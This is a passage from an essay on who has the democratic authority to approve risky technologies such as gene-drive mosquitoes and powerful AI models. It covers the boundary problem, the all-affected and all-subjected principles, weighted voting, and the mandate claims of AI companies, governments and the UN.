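A government may also stop a project that local communities have agreed to. Target Malaria had official permits, ethics approval and the agreement of local communities when it released a second kind of modified mosquito, again without a gene drive, on 11 August 2025. A week later officials sealed its insect enclosures, and the government soon ended the project. The ministry's announcement gave no reasons, according to Seneweb, though the authorities later cited biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* notes that the country's leader had seized power in a coup. The government could therefore hardly claim that the public had voted for its decision.

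Actual gene drives would be much harder to get consent for, because the mosquitoes are meant to spread. Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research*, report that participants preferred the term "community agreement", partly because "consent" suggests individual rights. They could not settle what counts as the community if the insects travel far, or what should happen if one community agrees and the next refuses. They wanted communities to be able to end an agreement later, which is easy with sterile males because they soon die out. But a village that changed its mind after the release of a gene drive might have no way to remove the drive.

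The method is also slow. Agreeing on a procedure with Bana alone took more than six months, and community engagement used about 23% of the project's budget in the country between 2016 and 2020. In Zawya's *Tools to end malaria are within reach, if Africa leads*, a Tanzanian programme nonetheless promises to deploy nothing without the consent of the affected communities. The promise will mean little until the programme specifies whose refusal would stop a deployment.

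### Putting it to a vote

A vote takes less work than years of meetings and counts everyone equally. In November 2016, people in Monroe County, Florida, voted on a proposed trial of genetically modified mosquitoes, after "No Consent" signs had gone up around the planned site. Kolopack and colleagues report that conflicting results from different parts of the county stalled the decision. Some residents then told the mosquito control board that releasing the mosquitoes without their informed consent would violate their human rights. In their view, a majority elsewhere in the county had not consented for them.

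Being outvoted is not the same as consenting. If two of the three passengers in Häggström's taxi wanted to jump the bridge, the driver still ought to let the third one out first. But nobody can leave the world, so when people disagree about a risk to everyone, some of them will have to live with a decision they opposed. A majority vote at least ensures that they are the minority. Such a vote is also easier to defend when the majority shares the danger than when it votes to put a factory next to someone else's village.

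Majority rule works less well for decisions that nobody can reverse. People who lose an election can usually accept the result because they may win the next one and repeal the laws they oppose. But a later vote could not undo an extinction or recall a gene drive that had already spread across the country. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority for such decisions, although a high threshold gives a minority some of the blocking power that made the universal veto unattractive.

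Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not fit decisions on this scale, but that AI companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the whole population. He expects their plans to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people without clear democratic approval. He calls for elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters are well informed about them, but in August 2025 he saw neither condition met.

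The columnist in Daily Maverick also wants a vote on AI, but admits to having "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". A question about AI in general would be too vague to bind anyone, and a separate vote on every new model would require voters to judge technical evidence that experts disagree about. Voters could more reasonably decide how much total risk to accept, for what benefits, and which body should be able to stop a company that exceeded the limit.

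## Deciding who is entitled to a say

A vote on how much risk to accept needs a list of voters, and the voters can't draw up that list themselves. Suppose the valley council that approved a cheap dam now puts it to a vote of the valley's 1,000 residents. Another 1,500 people farm the land downstream, outside the valley, and they want a vote too because the water would reach them if the dam burst. The residents could hold a ballot on whether to include the farmers, but someone would first have to decide whether the farmers may vote in it. They would probably win if allowed to vote and could easily lose otherwise. Another ballot to settle that would raise the same question.

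Political theorists call the question of who is entitled to a say the boundary problem. Lagerspetz (2015) points out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that a group can't settle its own membership democratically, because each vote on who belongs would require an earlier vote on who could take part, and so on without end. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) gives the conflict in Northern Ireland as a practical example. A fair referendum on the same question could produce different results in Northern Ireland, the whole island of Ireland and the whole United Kingdom.

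Existing democracies mostly ignore the problem, because conquest, treaties and accident set their borders long ago. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 article named the problem, admitted that however well a community votes, its decisions depend partly on earlier, undemocratic decisions about who belongs to it. The political theorist Robert Goodin quotes this admission in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, a collection edited by Bowman (2022).

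### What touches all

The oldest proposed answer comes from Roman private law. In 531 the emperor Justinian ruled that when several guardians looked after one child, all of them had to agree before anyone could end the arrangement, because what touches all in the same way must be approved by all. This raised no boundary problem, since everybody knew who the guardians were. Medieval rulers and lawyers applied the maxim to public affairs, such as emergency taxes, and some weakened it. The 13th-century English jurist Henry de Bracton required only that everyone concerned be summoned to a hearing, where they could speak but could not veto the decision.

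*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (Warren, 2024) describes how the idea has entered democratic theory over the last few decades. Its modern form is the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave it an influential formulation in 1970, thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it might extend voting rights across borders. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

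Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate, others get worse storms, and one government sends soldiers to stop him. Even if the United States expected to benefit and its voters approved, people in the countries that lose would have had no say. Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have some influence over the project.

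### Everyone votes on everything

Working out whom a decision affects is harder than it looks. Suppose a town can either build a road through Anna's field or leave things as they are, and without the road Ben's shop will close for lack of customers. If only people whose lives the decision actually changes may vote, Anna gets a vote if the town ends up building the road, and Ben gets one if it doesn't, so nobody would know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. Goodin concluded in 2007 that the vote must include everyone whom any of the available options might affect.

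That is a very large group. The town could have spent the money on something else, such as a hospital in another country, so people in that country also have an interest in the road. Goodin accepted this consequence. His ideal, in a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, would allow "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was impractical and suggested seeking the closest workable approximation.

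Lagerspetz objects that there is no obvious way to measure closeness. If all of humanity can't vote on the road, a national vote isn't necessarily better than a local one, because whatever made the world too large may also make the country too large. Goodin's reading is also no help to people who hoped to use the all-affected principle to draw boundaries, because it implies that an ideal world would have none. Anyone who has to draw one needs some other principle.

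These are serious objections to using the principle for every decision. They have less force when a technology endangers everybody, because all of humanity is then affected, regardless of how else the money could have been spent. But the principle has to count possible effects. Lagerspetz's own careful version covers only people whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly, and someone facing a one-in-a-million chance of death is not likely to be affected at all. Under that wording, nearly everyone whom a catastrophe would kill has no claim to a say beforehand.

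Warren tries to save the principle by narrowing it. He counts only essential interests, meaning those that bear on developing one's abilities and on governing one's own life, with other people where necessary. Food, safety and education qualify, but getting a seat at a new film doesn't. The more deeply a decision affects such interests, the stronger the claim to influence it. This also answers a well-known example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several men want to marry the same woman. Her choice affects all of them, but giving them a vote on it would take away her control over her own life, which is what Warren wants the principle to protect.

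People can also have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray include speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest, belonging to a union, and rules that oblige decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. Warren imagines overlapping bodies that each deal with one issue, such as trade, migration or climate, and points out that UN agencies and treaty organisations already do some of this. The idea is less unusual than it sounds, since Dahl counted 1,467 separate political bodies in the New York area alone.

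Warren's reply avoids a worldwide vote on a town's road, but someone has to decide which interests are essential, and people will disagree about that. Weaker forms of influence can also achieve very little if a company reads every comment and then does what it had always planned. But staying alive is an essential interest on any account, so the narrower principle still includes everyone whom a dangerous technology might kill.

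Including too many people can be as bad as including too few. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, in which another million also vote. Goodin thought this harmless because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out, but they would do so only roughly. If a million people each tossed a coin, the gap between yes and no would typically be around 1,000 votes, as large as the whole affected group. Even if the 1,000 all agreed, they would lose about 16% of the time. Lagerspetz's main worry is that outsiders vote on prejudice or trivial interests. If just 50.1% of the million voted against them, the 1,000 would lose. In a worldwide vote on gene-drive mosquitoes, people who have never been near malaria could outvote people who catch it every year.

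Exclusion may also not be the real problem. Dahl's friend might have been objecting to how much more powerful the United States was than his own country. If the two countries had been equally able to affect each other, he might have been content to vote at home. Fung and Gray allow for this in the most modest use they describe for the all-affected principle, which is as an early warning. What looks like wrongful exclusion may then turn out to be a denial of basic rights or equal citizenship. However, equal power wouldn't be enough with a technology that endangers everyone. If every country had a company able to release a dangerous AI model, power would be more evenly spread, but each person would be at the mercy of nearly 200 companies.

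### Unequal stakes

The valley's residents might lose cheap electricity, while the farmers downstream might lose their lives. If people should have a say because a decision affects them, Varelius's idea of power in proportion to stakes seems natural. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) similarly argue that a person's vote on each decision should be weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects their interests, compared with everyone else's.

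They use a case with three people and three decisions. In a concrete version, three neighbours in one building each badly want a change to their own flat that would slightly annoy the other two. With equal votes, all three changes fail by two votes to one. If votes are instead weighted by how much each change matters to each person, say 6 for the owner and 2 for each neighbour, every change passes by 6 to 4, and all three people have more control over their own lives.

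Weighted votes have been used to give the rich more power. Lagerspetz notes that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid, and that in Prussia the richest 13% to 20% of men could dominate politics. Defenders of these systems argued that public decisions affected the rich more. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money at stake is a poor measure of how much someone's life depends on a decision. A few poor people about to lose land that is central to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment. Angell and Huseby also think that control over one's life matters more to those who have little of it, but they concede that some rich people would end up with more influence than some poor ones.

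Angell and Huseby reject two rival schemes. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone in the world the same total voting power, to divide as they like among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that this equalises voting power for its own sake. A Swede and a Frenchman who both fell in love with Australians would get different weights in Australian elections only because France is more powerful than Sweden. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give extra weight to people who are worse off than justice requires. The farmer in Malawi would then probably count for more than an American engineer. But people disagree about what justice requires, and this scheme would settle that question before anyone voted.

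Lagerspetz makes a similar complaint about weighting in general. It works only if people already agree on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how much, and how to balance them fairly, and those are the things politics is mostly about. The release of an AI model shows how damaging this is. Count a death as a loss of 1, and suppose that cancelling the release would cost each of the company's 5,000 employees a hundredth of that. Leave aside any benefits to outsiders. If the release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the total stakes are:

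outsiders: 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

employees: 5,000 × 0.01 = 50

The employees would have less than 1% of the votes, although each of them would count for 10,000 times as much as an outsider. But an employee who thinks the risk is one in a trillion will get a different result:

outsiders: 8,000,000,000 × 0.000000000001 = 0.008

The employees would now have over 99.9% of the votes. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about who should decide whether to take it, and no vote could settle that disagreement unless the weights had already been chosen. Giving everyone an equal vote avoids this problem, and when extinction is the main concern, weighting votes by stakes would make them nearly equal anyway.

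### People who take no orders

The all-subjected principle is narrower. It holds that everyone bound by a body's rules should have a say in them. Olympe de Gouges relied on it during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. One advantage of the principle is that one can tell from the rules whom they bind, without tracing the effects of each decision around the world. It also explains why citizens get equal votes on laws that affect them very unequally. A law about fishing quotas binds a schoolteacher as much as anyone else, even if it makes no difference to her.

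Goodin remarks in Bowman's collection that people who are attached to the present list of voters often appeal to the all-subjected principle, then quickly back away when they learn that it would add a great many names. States make laws for people abroad too. American law forbids breaking into American computers from anywhere in the world, so a farmer in Malawi is subject to at least that law. In the same collection, Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius reject several ways of specifying who counts as subject to a law. In 2024 they proposed treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle. That seems right, because a law that threatens people with prison obviously affects them. Warren likewise describes subjection as one important way of being affected, and complains that people who look only at subjection miss whatever governments and companies do to outsiders without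 commanding them.

A risk that comes with no command does not make people subjected in the ordinary sense. The billionaire in Texas gives no orders to anyone abroad, and the day after an AI company releases a model, the farmer is still allowed to do everything he could do the day before. But he cannot disobey a risk, whereas someone living under a bad law can break it and accept the punishment, and in that respect the farmer is worse off. Gray, in a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, argues that people's influence should follow the power others hold over them, so that they can defend themselves against domination.

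It seems better to call people "subjected" only when they are under someone's command, and to accept that people can have a claim to a say without being under anyone's command. If being at another's mercy also counted as subjection, the farmer would be subjected to every foreign government with nuclear weapons and to every company that might release a dangerous model. The all-subjected principle would then cover nearly as many people as the principle it was meant to improve on.

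### One release under both principles

For a company that releases a powerful AI model worldwide, with some small chance of catastrophe, the two principles give these answers:

| Who | Affected? | Subjected? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's employees | Yes | Yes, to their managers' orders |
| Citizens of its home country | Yes | To the laws on AI, but not to the company |
| Customers abroad | Yes | Only to terms of use they have accepted |
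| A farmer in Malawi who never uses AI | Yes | No |

People not yet born would also be affected, though they can't take part. Rival companies are affected too, which is one reason González-Ricoy and Magaña, in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, reject the all-affected principle as a way to share out control of a company. They argue that giving competitors a vote would slow decisions and distort the market. They prefer the all-subjected principle, because a company commands its staff but not its customers or neighbours. They recognise that this principle alone could leave a company unaccountable for harming outsiders, so they combine it with separate requirements of justice or with a restricted form of the all-affected principle. They still think the case is mostly against giving outsiders a share in running the company.

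William Chan, a tutor at Cambridge Advance Online, reached a similar view about AI companies in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026). He argues that a company may deny outsiders an equal say in its research and internal oversight because employees share a culture and have to follow their managers' orders, while outsiders do neither. Outsiders affected by the company's work are entitled to some input, such as testing a product before its release, but not to the same authority as the staff. He thinks a bigger obstacle to ethical decisions is that employees who press for them have too little power, so he favours more democracy at work. But he admits that employees who share in the profits might all support a dangerous project, and concludes that democratic states have to control the companies from outside.

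This is a sensible division of labour for most products. A worldwide electorate couldn't run a laboratory, and a government can stop a release without sitting on the company's safety committee. But this division moves the boundary problem from the company to the state. If the company is American, the government that controls it represents about 4% of the people at risk. The farmer's government can ban the model in Malawi, which would protect him from a bad chatbot but not from a catastrophe that began in California.

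Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle as a basis for equal votes, but accepts that someone whose life a decision significantly affects normally has a right to be heard. He also thinks that the American government may have a duty to consider foreigners' interests, even though they have no right to vote in its elections. This would give the farmer more than he has now, though much less than an equal say. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, is more hopeful that a worldwide vote could eventually follow, though critics dismiss the idea as wildly unrealistic. He points out that votes for all came late within countries too, after earlier steps such as limiting what a ruler could do at will and finding ways to hold the ruler to account. For the farmer, the first step might be a rule that no company may put his life at risk just because its managers think the odds are good.

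## Checking whether the decision-makers have the authority to decide

Such a rule would move the decision from the managers to somebody else, who would also need a right to make it. Suppose three parties in the valley each claim the final word on the cheap dam. The council says the residents elected it. The council's engineers say they understand dams and the councillors do not. A private dam-builder says none of its dams has ever burst, so the valley would be safest leaving the choice to the company. The council is appealing to a fair procedure, the engineers to expertise, and the builder to good results.

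Expertise and good results usually go together, but the engineers may know more about dams than anyone else and still choose badly because a new dam would keep them in work.

### What gives someone the right to decide

Elected governments get their authority mainly from fair procedure, and voters can replace a parliament that passes a foolish law. Nobody elects a scientific academy, so it can get authority from a procedure only if an elected body delegates a decision to it and can take the decision back. A company's shareholders elect a board, which appoints a chief executive. That is a reasonable way to decide what happens to the shareholders' money, but it gives the board no right to decide for people who own no shares. Some AI companies have experimented with boards that are supposed to serve the public as well, but Lazar and Pascal think that even a well-intentioned board can't adequately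 represent the societies that AI will transform.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that procedure matters even when the decision is good, because listening to people is part of treating them as equals. They cite an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not persuade participants that it was fair. It seemed fairer to them when they could discuss the result and change it, even though 80% of the groups left the division as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that these groups may have found the division hard to improve. The experiment measured only whether people felt that the procedure was fair, and a company could produce that feeling without giving up any power.

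Their other argument, which does not depend on how people feel, follows the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that a just society lets people help determine the conditions in which they act. If an AI system shapes what a group of people can do, those people should help govern it, or someone else will dominate them.

Someone who cares only about results will treat procedures as tools. A trial, for example, is worth having because it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that democracy is then open to replacement by anything that works better. Its defenders often reply with Condorcet's jury theorem, named after an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has a 51% chance of picking it. The chance that the majority gets it right is:

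1,001 voters: about 74%

10,001 voters: about 98%

If each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, however, the majority of 10,001 voters will be right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, though versions with weaker conditions exist. They add that the theorem could also be used to support decisions by a panel of experts. In a vote on whether a new AI model is dangerous, most people would rely on the same few news reports, so their mistakes would not cancel out.

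A company that has released twenty AI models without a disaster can also appeal to results. Its record is decent evidence that its next product will work. But no company has ever caused human extinction, so the record is poor evidence about that risk.

### How far expertise goes

Experts have the best claim to decide factual questions. Kent objected when the Brookhaven physicists also decided how much danger was acceptable, and knowing physics does not help with that. Perhaps moral philosophers could decide it instead. Steingrüber and Baum consider this possibility for the narrower question of what rules an AI model should follow. They call an approach epistocratic if experts in ethics choose the rules, and democratic if everyone affected does.

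Moral experts disagree, and nobody can prove which of them is right. If we were certain of the correct rules, we could justify imposing them by showing that they were correct. Steingrüber and Baum say that our uncertainty leaves a "justificatory gap", which democrats hope to fill by letting everyone affected take part in the choice. Otherwise, the democrats argue, some people would be using AI to force others to live by values they reject.

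Steingrüber and Baum are not sure that anybody would be coerced. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat and everyone has to shop through that assistant, its designers have restricted your freedom. But if you can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher's, they coerce you no more than the owner of a vegan shop does. Experts could therefore choose the rules without coercing anyone, as long as people had several differently designed models to pick from. Experts could also try to allow for moral uncertainty by weighting each moral theory by its plausibility and choosing the option that scores best overall. Democratic approaches also face a problem much like the boundary problem, because somebody has to choose the voting rules before anyone can vote. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly.

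This is a good argument about meat, because you can switch to a different assistant. It doesn't apply to catastrophic risks, because the farmer in Malawi can't protect himself from one company's dangerous model by using another company's safe one.

### A green light as well as guardrails

Most proposals for controlling AI are safety limits, or guardrails. Lazar and Pascal argue that the public should first decide whether it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. By this they mean an AI system that can do any mental task at least as well as the median human. The cover of their essay gives the date as March 2023, but they look back on 2023 as a finished year, so they probably wrote it in early 2024. Their argument goes roughly like this:

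- AGI could do more than any earlier invention to disrupt economies, politics and culture.
- In a democracy, people should govern together as equals, at least through their representatives.
- AGI is not inevitable. People can choose not to build it, just as they have held back from cloning humans.
- At present, a few people at very few companies are making that choice.
- A democracy should therefore not let them pursue AGI without a public decision in favour.

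Guardrails can't replace the decision about whether to build something, because rules about how to build it presuppose that someone will. For example, a town debating the height of the fence around its new prison is no longer debating whether to have the prison.

Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that asks for the public's views still sets the agenda and decides which issues the public can weigh in on. Once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, Lazar and Pascal expect financial interests to determine its agenda, whatever its legal structure. If the public did vote for AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public project alongside the private ones.

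The argument is weakest where it moves from a technology's large effects to the need for a public vote. Nobody voted on the printing press or the internet, though both changed society enormously. But Lazar and Pascal treat AGI differently because it could end democracy even if it always did what people told it to. A system that was better than humans at most mental tasks would probably be better at governing too. Officials would be tempted to let it carry out policies, then write them, and eventually decide what the policies were for. Voters might not be able to take back the government once they had handed it over, whereas they could still pass laws about printing if they regretted allowing the press.

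A company's right to decide seems to weaken as the stakes rise. A furniture maker needs nobody's permission to sell a new chair. Customers can buy a different one, a court can make the company pay anyone the chair injures, and parliament can ban it next year. These reasons for leaving the decision to the company weaken as the possible harm grows, and none applies if the harm is human extinction. A writer at Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who was the first to develop nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. The argument applies less to some AI products, such as a model that drafts emails, because their risks are closer to those of a chair than to those of a nuclear weapon.

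Approval from American voters would still leave out most of the people at risk. Erman and Furendal (2022), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the assumption that AI needs global governance that is at least minimally democratic and fair. When they wrote, it consisted largely of ethics guidelines that bound nobody. They set three conditions for any theory of what would be good enough:

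- It should consider democratic values, political bodies and ways of making decisions together, not separately.
- It should count the distribution of AI's benefits and burdens as part of fairness, and not only how AI systems treat individuals.
- It should build the controls into a range of basic institutions, not only ones that deal with AI.

A worldwide vote would not meet the second condition if a few countries still kept most of the benefits. Erman and Furendal present these conditions as limits on a theory rather than a theory in themselves. Wielinga and Buijsman complain that the two say little about why legitimacy requires democracy, and so are unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks good results are enough.

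### The case against wider participation

Some philosophers who care about democracy nevertheless think that it is a mistake to involve more people in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to doing so:

- The demand has weak grounds, because it does not respond to a real need for legitimacy.
- It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing ways of governing.
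- Participation uses a lot of resources, and this leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted, so it causes oversights and moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

There are strong objections to holding public meetings about every AI system. Suppose a hospital buys a program to schedule appointments. The hospital already answers to a health ministry and the courts. Only people with free evenings would come to the meetings, and they might discuss the program's faults without noticing that the hospital has too few nurses. Patients who get worse appointments because the program is biased need it fixed more than they need a seat on a committee.

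The objections have much less force against one decision about whether to allow a technology that might kill everyone. It is hard to deny that such a decision needs legitimacy, and making it once would take far less time and effort than thousands of meetings. Participation is redundant only if existing institutions are doing the job. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, which accompanied Amodei's television interview, reported that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their models for safety, and that companies and their leaders were largely policing themselves.

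Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and he doesn't conclude that companies should do as they like. He thinks the question is more how to democratise AI than whether to. A regulator that could refuse a release and had to explain its decisions to an elected legislature would fit his proposal well. If the legislature had also voted on whether companies may pursue AGI, Lazar and Pascal would have most of what they want.

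Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics more generally. They identify eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions, and explain how to resist each one. They accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks, and warn only against dismissing it too early and for bad reasons. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means.

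That disagreement matters because companies often use "democratising AI" to mean only giving people access to it. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues begin *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* with the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a kit with real uranium that American parents could buy for their children in the 1950s. The kit gave a family some uranium but no say over nuclear weapons. Similarly, making a chatbot cheap gives people access to AI without letting them govern it together. An objection to one meaning of the phrase often doesn't apply to another. For example, the resources needed are a serious problem if democratising AI means inviting everyone to help design it, but few are needed if it means that an elected body has to approve the most dangerous projects.

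### Whether silence counts as permission

An AI company might say it already has all the permission it needs. It owns or rents its computers, pays its staff, sells to willing customers and breaks no law, and in a free country people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. The Townhall columnist adds that competition protects people from tyranny in the private sector, and argues that a vote can provide legitimacy without providing competence, which is what an economy runs on.

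Property and the absence of a ban give the company a legal right to develop AI, but not a moral right to endanger other people. A quarry owner may blast their own rock but may not let it hit a neighbour's house, even if no statute mentions quarries. The columnist also says that democracy is good because it lets people consent to the power that governs them and remove it when it fails, but voters have no way to remove Amodei or Altman.

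Whether a legislature's inaction counts as permission depends, as with Hume's sleeping passenger, on how easy it would have been to object. A parliament that debates a ban on dangerous AI models and votes it down has made a decision for which voters can hold its members to account, but a parliament that never holds the debate has not. The Townhall columnist approves of how difficult the American founders made it for Congress to pass anything large-scale that was destructive or divisive. But if passing laws is that hard, the lack of a law is weak evidence that Congress approves of what companies are doing. The slowness of political institutions adds to the problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

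Whether silence counts as permission also depends on the default. Most companies may go ahead until someone stops them. But Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators have to approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments beforehand. He suggests that governments could eventually require the same for the largest AI training runs, and that a run should not go ahead if the regulator can't be assured that the risks are low enough. This rule, under which silence counts as refusal, is a more practical version of Lazar and Pascal's green light than a referendum, though the legislature would still have to decide what the regulator may approve.

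Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in". A week later he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

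Encouragement from an elected president is a better mandate than silence, and it may be the closest thing American AI companies have to permission. But Congress did not vote on it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is odd for a constitution, which usually stops powerful people from judging their own conduct. The accord, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes it, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and leaves open whether any of this should become law.

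### What company leaders say about their mandate

In an interview, Amodei admitted that no one elected him. The Townhall columnist wrongly dates the interview to November 2026. It almost certainly aired on 16 November 2025, because the trailer, CBS News' *Anthropic*, had announced it for a Sunday and Fortune (2025) reported it on Monday 17 November. Since then Amodei has written much more about who should decide.

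In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He wanted them to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation.

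In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed tends to favor whoever is ahead, which is a good reason for someone without a stake in the race to set it, even if the limit itself is a good idea.

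Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) did ask for legislation. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the pace of frontier AI, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He would therefore let legislators decide much of how companies build AI, while his company decided for itself whether to continue. He argues that the questions of how and whether to build AI belong together, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The risk does depend on those choices, but that doesn't make the builders the right people to answer both questions, since the people affected may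 not want AI even if it can be built safely.

Obsolete argues that the fundamental problem is that Amodei has already decided for everyone else to build the technology, so the public can only offer input. Any legitimate democratic process, it argues, would start by deciding whether to build it. Obsolete also claims that nobody would vote for AGI if given the chance, which is a guess. It blames Amodei more than perhaps anyone else, which is unfair because rival companies are building the same thing, though that may not excuse any of them.

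Someone who admits to having no mandate may still be able to use their power well. A passer-by who finds a lost child has to look after it, even though nobody appointed them. They may do whatever can't wait and should look for the parents, but they may not take the child to live abroad. Similarly, a company head without a mandate could keep existing models secure and help set up a body that has one, but would have the least right to take steps that body could never reverse. Amodei's call for legislation is like looking for the parents. Training much more powerful models in the meantime is harder to defend this way. The comparison is also generous to AI companies, because the passer-by did not create the emergency.

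### Whether governments would do better

In the month of the first essay, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. In the exchange, which Obsolete reproduces, he said he would, to "the right combination of governments". When she pressed him, he said he didn't know about handing it over, but could imagine joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which would take years to arrange. He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company.

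Anthropic set "red lines" for the American government's use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. In CBS News' *Full interview*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that crossing the lines would be "contrary to American values". A company may normally refuse to sell something, but an elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to say what American values require. But a government that wanted to use AI to make sure it could never lose an election could no longer base that claim on a fair procedure, and a company's refusal might be one of the few checks left.

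Government control solves the problem only to the extent that the people at risk can control the government. An elected government ran the Manhattan Project, but the families downwind of the Trinity test had no more say than if a private company had built the bomb. If the United States nationalised its AI companies, Americans would gain a vote on who ran them, but a farmer in Malawi would still have no say, and he might find it even harder to learn what the risks were if the work became a military secret.

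Belfield proposes a joint project by the United States, its allies and private companies, which he thinks could be more legitimate than one run by big technology companies or a single state. The international network of AI safety institutes he describes consists of the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Singapore. If all of them joined, the project would represent about 1.1 billion people, or 14% of the people at risk, compared with about 4% for the United States alone.

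The United Nations comes closer to including everyone. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). allAfrica (2026) reports that he described power moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". He said the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. At the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance that July, 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

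But the UN represents governments, not people. India and Barbados have one vote each in the General Assembly, and many members' citizens can't vote their governments out. The UN may have a better claim to decide than any company or single government and still be unable to make anyone comply. Guterres admitted that it is not adequately equipped for the shift in power he described. It can't force the United States to cooperate, and Trump had told the assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

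Guterres also asked for guardrails, such as common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, and said the aim was not to stop innovation. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came closer to asking for a veto. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. That would give a small country real authority over the AI it buys, though not over a model running elsewhere.

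## Giving people a say in practice

A government that can switch off a technology still has to find out what its citizens want. Public bodies and companies have tried several ways of asking people about genetic engineering and AI, though in the earliest case the scientists mostly consulted each other.

### Scientists set their own rules

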